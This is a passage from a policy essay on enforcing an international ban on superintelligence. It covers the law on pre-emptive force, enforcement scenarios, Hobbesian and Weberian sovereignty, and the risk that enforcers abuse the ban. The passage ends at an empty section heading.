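Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from using force against each other. Apart from Security Council authorisation, the main exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Training an AI model is not an armed attack. The MIRI draft cites Article 51 anyway and argues that the scale and speed of the threat may require pre-emptive action.

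Lawyers disagree about whether a state may ever strike first. Those who would allow it usually start with the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that was supplying rebels in Canada. In December 1837 British forces crossed the Niagara River, set the boat on fire and sent it towards the falls. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, later wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test and claimed to have met it.

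An attack on a data centre that had just passed 10²⁴ FLOP would fail that test. No attack on another country would be imminent, and the data centre's owners might not want one. The attacker would also usually have a choice of means, since the draft itself lists milder measures such as sanctions.

Supporters of the draft could reply that Webster was thinking of soldiers and boats. If a superintelligence would be unstoppable once it existed, the last chance to act would come before anyone could see an attack coming. The Bush administration made a similar argument about weapons of mass destruction in 2002, when it called for adapting the idea of an imminent threat. Many governments rejected this. In 2004 a panel appointed by the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, accepted force against an imminent attack but not against a more distant danger. The panel said a government with good evidence of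 a distant danger should take its case to the Security Council.

The Council had already considered an attack on a technology. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, to stop Iraq from building a bomb. Twelve days later the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the Charter and said Iraq was entitled to redress. Even the United States voted in favour, though the resolution imposed no sanctions. Iraq belonged to the NPT and accepted inspections, while Israel had not joined. The strike may have backfired. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that it led Iraq to start a determined and secret weapons programme.

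State practice since then has been less clear. When Israel destroyed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, the Council said nothing and few governments protested. Lawyers are still arguing about the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026. In Just Security's collection *U.S.-Israel-Iran War*, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen ask whether the idea of force that is "illegal but legitimate" is returning. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the attack as part of a deliberate, escalating pattern. Silence or approval after such attacks could gradually change the law, but it has not yet created a right to bomb research projects.

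In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to amount to an imminent armed attack, so the United States could not use force against it in self-defence. They were writing about military and economic competition, not a system that might kill everyone, and a court that believed in that danger might rule differently. Grimal and Pollard (2023) defend using force against some threats that are not yet imminent, though they call their own case provocative.

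Corn and Jensen think the law leaves more room for sabotage. Quietly corrupting the data a rival uses to train its models would probably not count as force, but it could still be unlawful intervention if it was meant to coerce the other government in matters that are its own to decide. That is a difficulty for a ban, because an enforcer would be sabotaging the project to make a government give up a policy it had chosen.

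### Could members excuse an attack in advance?

Under Article XII, members of the draft treaty would agree not to retaliate against a measured protective action or treat it as aggression. This agreement has a reasonable basis when the target is another member, because a state can consent to the use of force on its own territory. In 2000 African governments agreed that the African Union could intervene in any member state to stop war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity. Lawyers still disagree about whether a government can withdraw such consent when troops arrive.

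An outsider has not consented to the treaty, and the members can't give away its rights. Article 53 of the Vienna Convention voids a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't agree to set it aside. The lawyers who drafted the convention gave the UN Charter's rule against force as their leading example. Under Article 44, states couldn't save such a treaty by striking out the offending clause. If Article XII permitted members to bomb outsiders unlawfully, it could therefore void the whole treaty, including the inspections. The treaty's drafters could avoid this by requiring every protective action to comply with the Charter, but that would rule out most of the attacks they have in mind.

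Members could still promise each other not to retaliate. The outsider would keep its right to defend itself and to ask other countries for help, and some members might already have promised to defend it. A 1961 treaty, for example, commits China to help North Korea if anyone attacks it. If China joined the ban, North Korea did not, and the United States bombed a North Korean data centre, China would have promised both to defend North Korea and not to retaliate.

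### One data centre, four enforcers

Suppose a state without nuclear weapons refuses to join the ban and owns 10,000 H100 chips, which would have cost about $300 million in 2025. Each chip can perform about 990 trillion operations a second at the precision that the MIRI draft uses. The table shows how long all 10,000 would take to complete runs of different sizes at that rate without interruption, though real projects are slower.

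| Size of run | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model | 2.8 hours | 17 minutes |
| 10²⁴ FLOP, its ceiling for a new model | 28 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, near the largest published estimate for any model in 2025 | 19 months | 58 days |

The state would exceed the limit for a new model in a little more than a day, while the draft gives even a member 36 hours just to acknowledge a complaint.

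Passing the threshold would not give the state a superintelligence. Models that anyone can download, such as DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took four or five times as much computing as the threshold. The state could do better by downloading one and training it further. Even 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP was not enough for a superintelligence with the methods of 2025. But a state that ignored the ban on research could also improve its methods. If algorithms kept advancing at their recent rate, then by the time the 19-month run finished, the state could match it with about a sixth of the computing.

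The enforcers would have more warning than these times suggest. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the chips alone would draw about seven megawatts. Enforcers could probably find the building and its power lines by satellite before training began, but the images couldn't show whether the chips were training a new model or running an old one. To find that out, an enforcer would need a spy, a whistleblower or the state's cooperation.

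The United States could act within days, and would not have to show that the state had broken a promise. It could blacklist the data centre's owner, threaten foreign banks that dealt with the owner, and stop NVIDIA from replacing broken chips. These measures would not switch off the chips already running. Over 19 months they would probably wear down a state that depended on dollars, but 58 days might be too short. Washington could then try sabotage. As a last resort it could bomb the data centre and veto any Security Council resolution condemning the attack. It might instead leave a friendly government alone, as it did when Israel built nuclear weapons.

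An attack would have to comply with the laws of war as well as the Charter. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) explains that an attacker must treat a data centre as civilian unless the evidence shows that it contributes to military action or is intended to. Even then, the attacker has to weigh the harm to civilians who depend on it. For example, some banks reported outages when attacks hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in early 2026, according to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026). *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that data centre staff are in principle civilians and may not be targeted. The MIRI draft tells attackers to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements". That standard is looser than the law, and a treaty can't reduce the protection of civilians in a state that hasn't joined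 it.

The United States and China together could put far more pressure on the state without bombing it. It would have almost nowhere left to buy chips and few large markets to sell to. Most governments would probably give in before a 19-month run finished. But the two powers could hardly apply that pressure if one of them was protecting the state. A Chinese government could also find it very hard to keep its promise not to retaliate if the United States struck one of China's allies.

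A treaty coalition could refuse to trade with the state. This would have a fair chance of working over 19 months if the state relied on European or Japanese customers, but very little chance over 58 days. Conjecture and ControlAI's plan to treat dangerous research as an armed attack could settle how members treat each other, but it can't change what Article 51 of the UN Charter means for a state that never agreed. If sanctions failed, the coalition would have to ask the Security Council for authority to use force.

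The Security Council could order the state to stop or authorise an attack on the data centre, whether or not the state had joined a treaty. But it might not act quickly enough. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed sanctions within four days but authorised force only after 119 days, twice as long as 100,000 chips would need for the largest training run in the table. The invasion was also much easier to prove than a training run would be.

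### If the state has nuclear weapons

If the state has nuclear weapons, its data centre would be just as easy to hit, but an attacker would worry mainly about how the state would respond. *Superintelligence Strategy* points out that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and that burying one would push a project's cost to several hundred billion dollars.

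Yudkowsky accepted that danger in his *Time* essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. In the text on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk of large training runs. VICE's headline overstated this as a preference for nuclear war.

A rough calculation shows what his position implies. Suppose a nuclear war would kill 800 million people, about a tenth of humanity, and a superintelligence would kill everyone. If a strike carried a 1% risk of nuclear war and completely removed the danger from a project, it would save lives on average only if that project had more than a 0.1% chance of producing such a superintelligence. A training run just over 10²⁴ FLOP would be far below that threshold, since the world has already survived many larger ones. A run of unprecedented size with new methods could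 well be above it, at least by the estimates of people who fear superintelligence most. But enforcers might have to attack more than once, and ten such strikes would carry almost a 10% risk of nuclear war.

Governments have rarely been willing to take that kind of risk. President Johnson's advisers were unwilling to attack China's nuclear sites even before it had a bomb. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks whether world leaders would carry out aggressive sabotage. It notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China, and that most past sabotage has happened in wartime.

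Without a military strike, the four enforcers would have far fewer options. The United States could still use sanctions and sabotage. Together with China, it could put heavy pressure on Pakistan or North Korea, which both depend on Beijing, but India and Israel would be harder to isolate. A coalition of middle powers would struggle to cut off India, the world's most populous country. The Security Council could order sanctions on any of these four, since none has a veto, though China and the United States might protect their partners. If Russia, France or Britain refused to join, it could veto any sanctions.

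It would be better to bring such a state in before it started a project. This should be easier than it was with the NPT, because India would have had to give up its nuclear weapons to join, and no state yet has a superintelligence to give up. The MIRI draft could also offer the state a seat on the Executive Council, which would matter to a government that resented American and Chinese control. The seat would add another veto to the Council, but that may be a smaller problem than having a nuclear-armed state outside the treaty.

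A government might also stay out because it feared the enforcers. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that countries that thought American AI threatened their survival might take extreme preventive action against the United States, even if the technology could never do what they feared. Patell and Guest suggest that Washington could reduce this danger by demonstrating that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other nations' survival. An enforcer could similarly reassure outsiders by letting them inspect its own data centres.

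Under present policy, the United States could well be the nuclear-armed state that refuses to join. Its refusal would rule out enforcement by American hegemony, by the United States and China jointly, or by the Security Council, where it has a veto. That would leave only a treaty coalition, which could do little about the chips that American companies already had.

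## Would any of these enforcers be a world sovereign?

Whoever enforced the ban on a state that never joined would be making it obey a rule it had not accepted. Inside a country, the body that can make people obey rules they have not accepted is the sovereign. Trump's officials already describe far milder proposals as "globalist" control, while Miotti says his plan needs no global regulator. Which description fits depends on who enforces the ban and on what makes a sovereign.

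### A test

In chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes lists the rights of any sovereign, whether one person or an assembly. Five matter most for an enforcer. The sovereign judges what peace requires and what threatens it, and may act before any harm has happened. It makes the rules about what people may own and do. It settles disputes about facts as well as law. It commands the armed forces and raises the money to pay them. No subject may punish or depose it, because the subjects made their promises to each other and the sovereign promised them nothing.

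In a 1919 lecture, the German sociologist Max Weber added the condition of legitimacy, defining a state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly of legitimate force within a territory. Craig's *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* applies this to the whole world, using four marks from the political theorist Alexander Wendt. A world state would have a monopoly of force, its subjects would regard that force as legitimate, it could make and enforce law over all of them, and it could act as a single agent. Hobbes cared less about legitimacy. He thought people who submit to a conqueror out of fear have a sovereign just as much as people who choose one.

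The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a more abstract idea, the "singleton", in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and who holds which territory. A world government would be a singleton, and so would a superintelligent machine that nobody could resist, even if it stayed in the background and only kept the peace.

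All three writers had in mind power over everything, or at least everything important. An enforcer of the ban would begin with power over AI and leave taxes, schools and borders to national governments. It would be a de facto world sovereign if it had the final say on AI in every state and could compel them all to comply. Whether its power would spread to other matters is a separate question.

### Why Hobbes did not ask for one

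Hobbes never proposed a world sovereign in *Leviathan*, although his argument seems to lead to one. In chapter 13 he writes that kings are always in the "posture of gladiators", with their weapons pointing at each other and spies in each other's countries, which he calls a posture of war. But he thought this did not cause the misery that individuals suffer without government, because kings protect the "industry of their subjects" this way. People can still farm, build and trade behind a guarded frontier.

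Individuals also face a danger that states have mostly escaped. Hobbes says that the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others, so nobody is strong enough to be safe alone. States are much less equal in strength, and they can stay on guard at all times. Luxembourg, for example, had no realistic prospect of destroying Germany by a secret plot.

Supporters of a ban think superintelligence would remove both of these protections. Scher and colleagues argue that anyone who built a superintelligence, anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone. A small state with enough chips, or a company, could ruin the largest power in the world, possibly by accident, and borders would no longer protect anyone's industry. States would then be in roughly the same position as Hobbes's individuals.

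People said much the same about nuclear weapons. Deudney (2024), in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security*, describes a school of thought he calls nuclear one-worldism, which holds that nuclear weapons changed the world so much that only a revolutionary change in political order can make people safe. This school dominated the debate from 1945 until about 1960, partly because many people expected a nuclear war soon unless the world reorganised itself. Governments relied on deterrence instead, and no nuclear war has happened, so people who doubt the need for a world authority over AI can fairly point out that a similar proposal has so far proved unnecessary. But Deudney thinks the nuclear danger is growing again as arms control treaties collapse.

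The nuclear comparison does not settle the matter, because deterrence works on rulers who fear retaliation and can't deter a system that has escaped the people who built it. If superintelligence would probably escape, as the MIRI team thinks, states have a stronger reason to want a common power than they had in 1945. If it would be a powerful tool that its owners could control, deterrence might still work, and states would remain armed rivals with no common power over them. Either way, Hobbes's reasoning supports a common power only over the danger that frontiers can't keep out, because quarrels between states over fish or tariffs don't ruin their subjects' lives.

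### The candidates compared

The table shows what each enforcer could do if it had adopted the ban and was trying to enforce it. The MIRI draft, with its council of two, represents joint rule.

| | United States alone | United States and China | Treaty coalition | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges what is dangerous | Washington | The two together, though each may act alone | Members, separately or by vote | The Council, unless a permanent member objects |
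| Who must follow its rules | In practice, states that need its chips, banks or protection | Members, with pressure on everyone else | Members | All 193 UN members |
| Who settles disputes | American agencies and courts | The two, except when they dispute with each other | Depends on the treaty | The Council, though it is not a court |
| Whose forces it uses | Its own | Two separate armed forces | Those of willing members | Those of willing states |
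| Who could stop it | Congress, American courts or a later president | Either of the two | Enough members voting against or leaving | Any permanent member |
| Whom it could not compel | China, Russia and perhaps other nuclear states | Each other, and perhaps Russia | The United States, China and other nuclear states | The five permanent members and often their partners |
| Range of matters | AI, but with tools that reach much further | AI | AI | Any threat to the peace |

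None of the four would be a singleton, since each would face at least one state it could not compel. None would have a monopoly on force either, and the MIRI draft would even let any member use force against a dangerous project on its own judgment.

### The United States

On AI, an American enforcer would have most of the powers on Hobbes's list over a country such as Indonesia or Brazil. Washington would decide what was dangerous, write the rule, judge whether the country had broken it and punish any violation. Indonesians could not vote the American government out or appeal to anyone above it. By Weber's standard, the enforcer would mainly lack legitimacy, since many governments would regard the arrangement as bullying.

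But the United States would not be a world sovereign, because it could not compel China or Russia. Craig considers how this might change if American offensive weapons and missile defences became good enough to defeat the Russian and Chinese nuclear deterrents. The United States could then tell both countries to submit or face military defeat. He thinks this would create an American world state, but that attempting it would carry a tremendous risk of nuclear war. A large enough lead in AI might have the same effect. If Aschenbrenner is right about the military value of superintelligence, the United States could become a singleton by building the system that it forbade everyone else to build. This would not happen if the United States obeyed its own ban.

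An Indonesian might reply that it makes no difference to her whether China is exempt, since her own government would have to obey either way. That depends on whether her government has an alternative to the United States. While China sells chips and offers protection, a government that resents American rules can turn to Beijing, and several members of Pax Silica already court both sides. Hobbes's subjects, by contrast, may not transfer their obedience to another ruler without the sovereign's permission. If American pressure cut off the Chinese alternative too, the United States would be sovereign over AI in most of the world, though still not in China.

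### Legalised hegemony

The powers of the Security Council and of a two-power council need a different name, because these bodies would rule over some states and not others. International law has a useful term, "legalised hegemony". Simpson (2004) uses it in *Great powers and outlaw states* to describe how a legal order based on the equality of states has made room for great powers since the early nineteenth century. In *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson restates the definition as an arrangement in which a powerful elite of states has a superior status that minor powers recognise as a political fact. That status brings constitutional privileges, rights and duties, and states within the elite treat each other as rough equals.

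The definition fits the Security Council almost exactly. Five states have permanent seats and vetoes, the other 188 UN members accepted this by joining, and none of the five can give orders to another. The political scientist Ian Hurd goes further in *UN Security Council*, an essay published by E-International Relations. He writes that in 1945 governments accepted a legal superior for the first time, with no appeal from its decisions, and that the Council has since interpreted "peace and security" broadly enough to reach domestic policies on race, gender and human rights. The Charter normally keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, except when the Council is taking enforcement measures under Chapter VII.

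Hurd slightly overstates the Council's freedom when he calls its legal authority unlimited. In 1995 the appeals judges of the Yugoslav war crimes tribunal, which the Council had created, held that the Charter limits the Council's powers. But no court can routinely strike down the Council's decisions, and Hurd's main point still holds. He says the Council "oscillates between complete irrelevance and imperial domination", depending on whether its permanent members agree.

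So the Council already has much of a sovereign's legal authority, and over more matters than any other candidate. Ordering a ban would extend that authority to AI without creating a new ruler. If all five permanent members supported the ban, the other 188 UN members would have a sovereign on AI. They don't now, because the United States would veto the order.

The best argument against calling even a united Council a sovereign is that it has no army. Hobbes thought that whoever commands the armed forces is the sovereign, with or without any other title. When the Council authorised the war over Kuwait, American generals commanded the coalition, and the Council could not have sent them if Washington had refused. The argument is right about who holds the power, so the sovereign would be the permanent members acting together, with the Council as their legal instrument. That is still a kind of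 rule over everyone else, which is what Simpson's term describes.

A council of two under the MIRI draft would also be a legalised hegemony, at least over the states that joined. Those states would recognise the special position of the United States and China in a treaty, and the two would be equal to each other. The council's hegemony over states that stayed out would not be legalised, since they would not have recognised that position. Simpson suggests that the doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence, which few lawyers accept, could be seen as an attempt to extend legalised hegemony. The draft's article on protective action could be seen the same way. It gives every member an equal right to attack a dangerous project, but China could use that right against almost any state, while Belgium could not use it against China.

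The draft's treatment of outsiders is uncomfortably close to Hobbes's account of dissenters. He wrote that someone who refuses to join the commonwealth must either submit to its decrees or "be left in the condition of war he was in before", in which anyone may destroy him without injustice. The UN Charter's rule against force was meant to end that condition between states.

The draft's rules on leaving also resemble Hobbes's rules for subjects, who can't depose their ruler or go back to living without one unless the ruler agrees. A member that gave up its chip clusters could leave the treaty but would still be bound by the ban, since it could be attacked afterwards.

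There would be no sovereign between the two powers themselves. Hobbes describes the problem with bodies like this in chapter 16. An assembly with an even number of members, especially a small one, is often "mute and incapable of action" because the votes cancel out. If every member has a veto, he adds, the assembly does not really represent the people, since it will fall silent in the most important cases. For the ban, the most important case would be a suspected breach by one of the two powers. Hobbes says that a dispute without a judge "returns therefore to the sword again", so each power would have to rely on its own strength.

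When the two agreed, though, they would come closer to being a world sovereign over AI than any other candidate could at present. They would write the rules, decide who had broken them, control the supply of chips and command the world's two strongest militaries. Other governments would have nobody to turn to, because the rival that limits American power today by offering them protection would be America's partner.

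The strongest objection is Russia. It has about 5,500 nuclear warheads, and neither Washington nor Beijing could force it to do anything it regarded as surrender. Other nuclear states could also resist, if less easily. But the two powers might not need much force to enforce a ban on Russia, because it doesn't make advanced AI chips in significant numbers. If China and the United States both refused to supply any, Russia could not build superintelligence unless it already had enough hidden chips or someone discovered a method that needed very few. The two would then have something like sovereignty over Russia on this one matter, for as long as both kept to the agreement and chips remained the bottleneck.

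### Restraint without a ruler

Supporters of a treaty often hope that states can be safe without any ruler. The political theorist Daniel Deudney has worked out the most developed version of this idea. He adds a third kind of order to anarchy, in which nobody has authority, and hierarchy, in which some people obey others. He calls it "negarchy", according to a 2008 review of his book *Bounding Power* in *Ethics & International Affairs*. In a negarchy, order comes mainly from restraints that the members place on each other. His main example is the early United States, whose founders wanted the states to keep each other and the federal government in check.

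According to Craig, Deudney has two reasons for preferring negarchy to a world state. A world state that turned tyrannical could kill its citizens with nobody outside to stop it. A world state is also unnecessary, because the armies and strong executives that make governments dangerous were built up mainly to deal with foreign enemies. A government for the whole world would have no foreign enemies, so it could do without both.

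A treaty coalition would fit this description if its members inspected each other, kept their own armies and had no member strong enough to rule the rest. The middle-power plans come fairly close, and their members would have no sovereign among themselves.

Even if every state joined, a code that only forbade building superintelligence would fall well short of Bostrom's broader concept, a singleton, because states would still be free to pursue different goals in everything else. Bostrom says a self-enforcing moral code could amount to a singleton if it directed what world society did. Followers of the code he imagines favour each other until following it is in everyone's interest, which is roughly how the Montreal Protocol spread.

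Craig, a historian of the nuclear age at Cardiff University, thinks that Deudney's plan cannot work for nuclear weapons, and his objections are the best case against a coalition. He argues that states will not disarm unless they are certain that their rivals have. In 1946 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff said that even a "99% guarantee" against Soviet cheating would not be enough. Bombs are small and easy to hide, so a body that could provide real certainty would need the power to search and disarm anyone, which would make it a hierarchy whatever its founders intended. Craig also argues that states would not accept a body run by a rival. Stalin rejected the American plan for international control because only the United States could have supplied the inspectors and the troops, and Craig expects Russia and China to reject an American-led order today for the same reason.

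His argument about certainty is weaker for superintelligence than for nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs were being asked to give up a weapon they already had, whereas a government that fears superintelligence has its own reason not to build it. In the payoff example, the government that puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% needs to be only about 62% sure that its rival won't build. Even if it thought coming second would be as bad as the catastrophe, it would need to be roughly 89% sure. Mutual inspections might provide that much assurance without a world police force. But a government that saw little risk would not accept a ban even if it were certain that its rivals would comply.

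Large-scale AI training is also harder to hide than a bomb, at least for now, because a large cluster of AI chips doesn't fit in a truck. Inspectors who can find the buildings that hold these clusters don't need the right to search every house. If training came to need only a few dozen chips, Craig's objection would apply in full.

His last question, who would run the enforcement body, is harder to answer. A coalition without the United States and China could not compel them, and one that gave them vetoes would deadlock whenever either came under suspicion. Majority voting on the 15-seat council that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would avoid the deadlock. It would also move the coalition towards being a sovereign, because without vetoes it could act as a single agent, which is one of Wendt's four marks.

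Even so, the 15-seat council would depend on its members' armies. It could authorise action against the United States or China but could not carry it out unless other great powers were willing to fight. Its members would be bound mostly by trade, inspections and fear of the technology, an arrangement closer to Deudney's negarchy than to a state. The council would become a world sovereign if members gave it its own forces, strong enough to defeat any member's, and no current proposal includes that.

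### From one matter to everything

Hobbes would have doubted that a ruler could control AI and nothing else. He called the main rights of a sovereign "incommunicable, and inseparable". He wrote that a ruler could give away the right to coin money and still protect people, but that judges are useless without soldiers to enforce their decisions, and soldiers are useless without taxes to pay them. He blamed the English Civil War on the belief that the King, the Lords and the Commons shared these powers between them.

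Experience since then counts against the strong form of this claim. The United States has divided the powers of government among a president, Congress, the courts and the states since 1789, and has had one civil war in that time. But the weaker claim, that controlling one matter well requires control over other matters, deserves attention because the ban would require so much.

Controlling chips would be the least intrusive part of enforcement, because the enforcer would have to know where the large clusters are and could at first leave almost everyone else alone. But hospitals, banks and armies also depend on data centres. An enforcer that could approve or stop a country's computing could ask for concessions on trade or territory without any change to the treaty. This growth in its power would be hard to see, because each refusal would look like an ordinary safety decision.

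The enforcer might also have to monitor more computing as algorithms improved. At the recent rate of improvement, the MIRI draft's limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year and less than one after three. After four years, it would be about a fifth of a chip, which has less computing power than the graphics card in an expensive gaming computer at its peak speed. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say that doing so would be morally undesirable. They propose stopping the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

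Hobbes's sovereign also decides which doctrines threaten peace and who examines books before publication. Under that solution, the ban's technical body would do this for part of computer science, and governments would interview researchers to check that they had obeyed. This would affect few people, if the MIRI team is right about how many have the skills. An enforcer that watched researchers less closely would sooner or later have to watch many more computers.

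Force is the most likely way for an enforcer's power over AI to become power over everything. Craig argues that a world government without a monopoly on the most destructive weapons could not make a nuclear state obey, and would eventually collapse or have to fight such a state. If governments wanted an enforcer that could stop any state, even a nuclear-armed one, it would have to control nuclear weapons too, and could then settle any other dispute it cared about. If they accepted some risk from nuclear states and relied on chip controls and inspections to manage it, the enforcer's power could remain limited to AI.

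The European Union is the best example of a body that began with power over one matter and gained power over others. In 1951 France, West Germany and four neighbours put their coal and steel industries, which supplied the raw materials of war, under a joint High Authority that could tax and fine companies. The French foreign minister Robert Schuman, one of its founders, openly wanted it to be a first step towards a European federation. Today EU law overrides national law in many fields, and most members share a currency.

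The EU's growth also shows what can limit such a body. Every major extension of its powers needed a new treaty that all the members ratified. In 1954 the French parliament rejected a plan for a joint army, and member states have kept control of their armed forces ever since. Britain was able to leave without facing a threat of force. Under the MIRI draft, however, the Executive Council could amend the treaty without the consent of members that had no seat on it, and a country that left would still face the threat of force. The United States and China could each veto new powers for the Council, but their vetoes would not protect other countries from powers that suited both.

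The risk of a singleton may be greatest when the ban ends. Scher and colleagues want the restrictions to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, and one condition they suggest for lifting them is a globally monitored project that proceeds with caution. Bostrom points out that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use it to stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever controlled that project would therefore have a chance to become supreme over everything, even if the enforcer had regulated only AI until then.

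## What would stop the enforcer from abusing its position?

An enforcer could start its own superintelligence project during the ban. It would have plenty of chips, know more than anyone else about what others were doing, and face fewer competitors than any AI company does today. It could also use the ban against governments it disliked for other reasons, or keep the restrictions in force long after the danger had passed.

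### Building it behind the ban

In the *First Supplement* to *Perpetual Peace* (1795), the philosopher Immanuel Kant asked how to organise a state for a "race of devils". These intelligent devils know they need laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. Kant thought a good constitution could set their selfish aims against each other, so that they would behave in public as if they had no such aims. This approach would work better for some of the four candidate enforcers than for others.

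If the United States enforced the ban alone, no other government could check it. Congress, the courts and the staff of any secret American AI project would have to, and most of them might not know what the project was doing. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in 1944, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. An AI project would need far fewer people, so it could be easier to hide.

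The United States and China would watch each other, which is closer to Kant's solution. Their inspectors would be important, because a treaty without inspectors can fail badly. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has none, and the Soviet Union, one of its three official custodians, ran a secret germ weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, and the United States could not prove otherwise. Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

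Inspectors would not help if both governments decided to cheat together. In the payoff example, sole control of a superintelligence is worth 1 to a state and a catastrophe is worth −9 to every state. If two governments that put the risk of catastrophe at 5% built a superintelligence jointly, and each valued its share at x, each would expect a payoff of 0.95x − 0.45. This is positive when x is above about 0.47, so both would expect to gain from cheating if each share were worth half as much as sole control. Without a race, they could also work more carefully, and if that cut the risk to 2%, a share worth a fifth as much as sole control would be enough. Two governments that put the risk at 20% would refuse even if each valued its share as highly as sole control. A council of two is therefore safe from joint cheating only while at least one member thinks the risk is high enough to refuse.

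Other members would have few ways of finding out about abuse. The MIRI draft guarantees the technical body's full data only to the United States and China, so a whistleblower might be everyone else's best source. The draft voids any contract that would stop someone from reporting a breach, and it requires members to offer asylum to informants and their families. An American engineer could take evidence to Brazil. Scher and colleagues point out that nothing in the NPT protects informants from their own governments. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's Dimona reactor, described the country's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Under the draft, mistreating a whistleblower would breach the treaty, but the American and Chinese governments would judge complaints about it.

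A treaty coalition with its own inspectors and majority voting would be the hardest of the four to corrupt, because dozens of governments would have to take part in the abuse or fail to notice it. Its weak point would be any joint laboratory, such as ControlAI's proposed GUARD project, which could have skills and computing power that the members had denied themselves. In the Security Council, five permanent members would find it harder than two to agree to cheat, but any of them could veto an inspection of its own sites.

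The NPT shows the risk of relying on enforcers' promises to limit their own power. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline, and the treaty names no one to judge compliance. More than fifty years after the treaty took effect, all five recognised nuclear powers still have nuclear weapons. World stockpiles fell from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, mostly because the Cold War ended. But China's stockpile is growing, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

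The same five powers accept nuclear inspections only as far as they choose. Each volunteers some civilian sites, and the American agreement lets Washington exclude anything of direct importance to its national security. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear bombs, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the International Court of Justice for failing to pursue disarmament. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because the other six states had not accepted the court's jurisdiction. In 2016 the court narrowly dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute had existed when the islands sued.

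The MIRI draft would limit its enforcers from the start, so other countries would not have to wait for them to accept limits later. But the enforcers would still be tempted to cheat. Scher and colleagues write that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk from someone's covert project against the risk of nullifying the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. A government that wanted to build superintelligence could justify doing so by convincing itself that a rival already was.

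### The ban as a pretext

A government using the ban as a pretext might half believe its own case. In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the US deputy defence secretary, said the Bush administration had made weapons of mass destruction its main case for invading Iraq because everyone could agree on that reason alone. Superintelligence could also become the reason everyone agrees on, especially since the MIRI draft presumes the worst about any unapproved training run over the limits.

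The draft forbids using enforcement as a pretext for annexation or regime change. Annexation is easy to recognise, but a limited campaign can gradually turn into regime change. In March 2011 the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians in Libya and ruled out a foreign occupation. NATO kept bombing until October, by which time rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi. Russia, which had abstained in March, cited Libya when it vetoed a resolution on Syria that autumn.

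The draft requires an attacker to make a public statement, which other governments could then hold it to. The UN Charter similarly requires a state acting in self-defence to report to the Security Council immediately. When Nicaragua sued the United States for supporting rebels and mining its harbours, the International Court of Justice treated the lack of an American report as evidence about whether Washington believed its own claim of self-defence. The draft weakens its requirement by letting an attacker delay the statement until "security permits".

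Review by the Executive Council is the weakest safeguard, because the United States and China could each veto a finding against themselves. If either were the attacker, it could also influence when the attack had to end. The attack would have to stop if the coalition certified that the forbidden work had stopped, but the draft doesn't say who issues the certificate. If the technical body does, either country could veto it.

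The other power would act as a check when the attack threatened its friends or interests. It could impose sanctions or publicly accuse the attacker. It would have little reason to do either if neither power cared about the country under attack, or if the two had agreed to overlook each other's abuses.

An independent reviewer would be fairer but could not force a great power to comply. In June 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled against the United States in a case brought by Nicaragua. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and in October it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. Still, Nicaragua got an authoritative ruling, which the United States could not block. A victim of an American or Chinese attack could not expect that from the Executive Council.

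Inspections could also be a pretext for spying. American officials told newspapers in January 1999 that their intelligence agencies had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers in other countries and place auditors in organisations they considered high-risk. They would learn a lot about French or Indian companies that compete with American and Chinese ones.

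### A ban without an end

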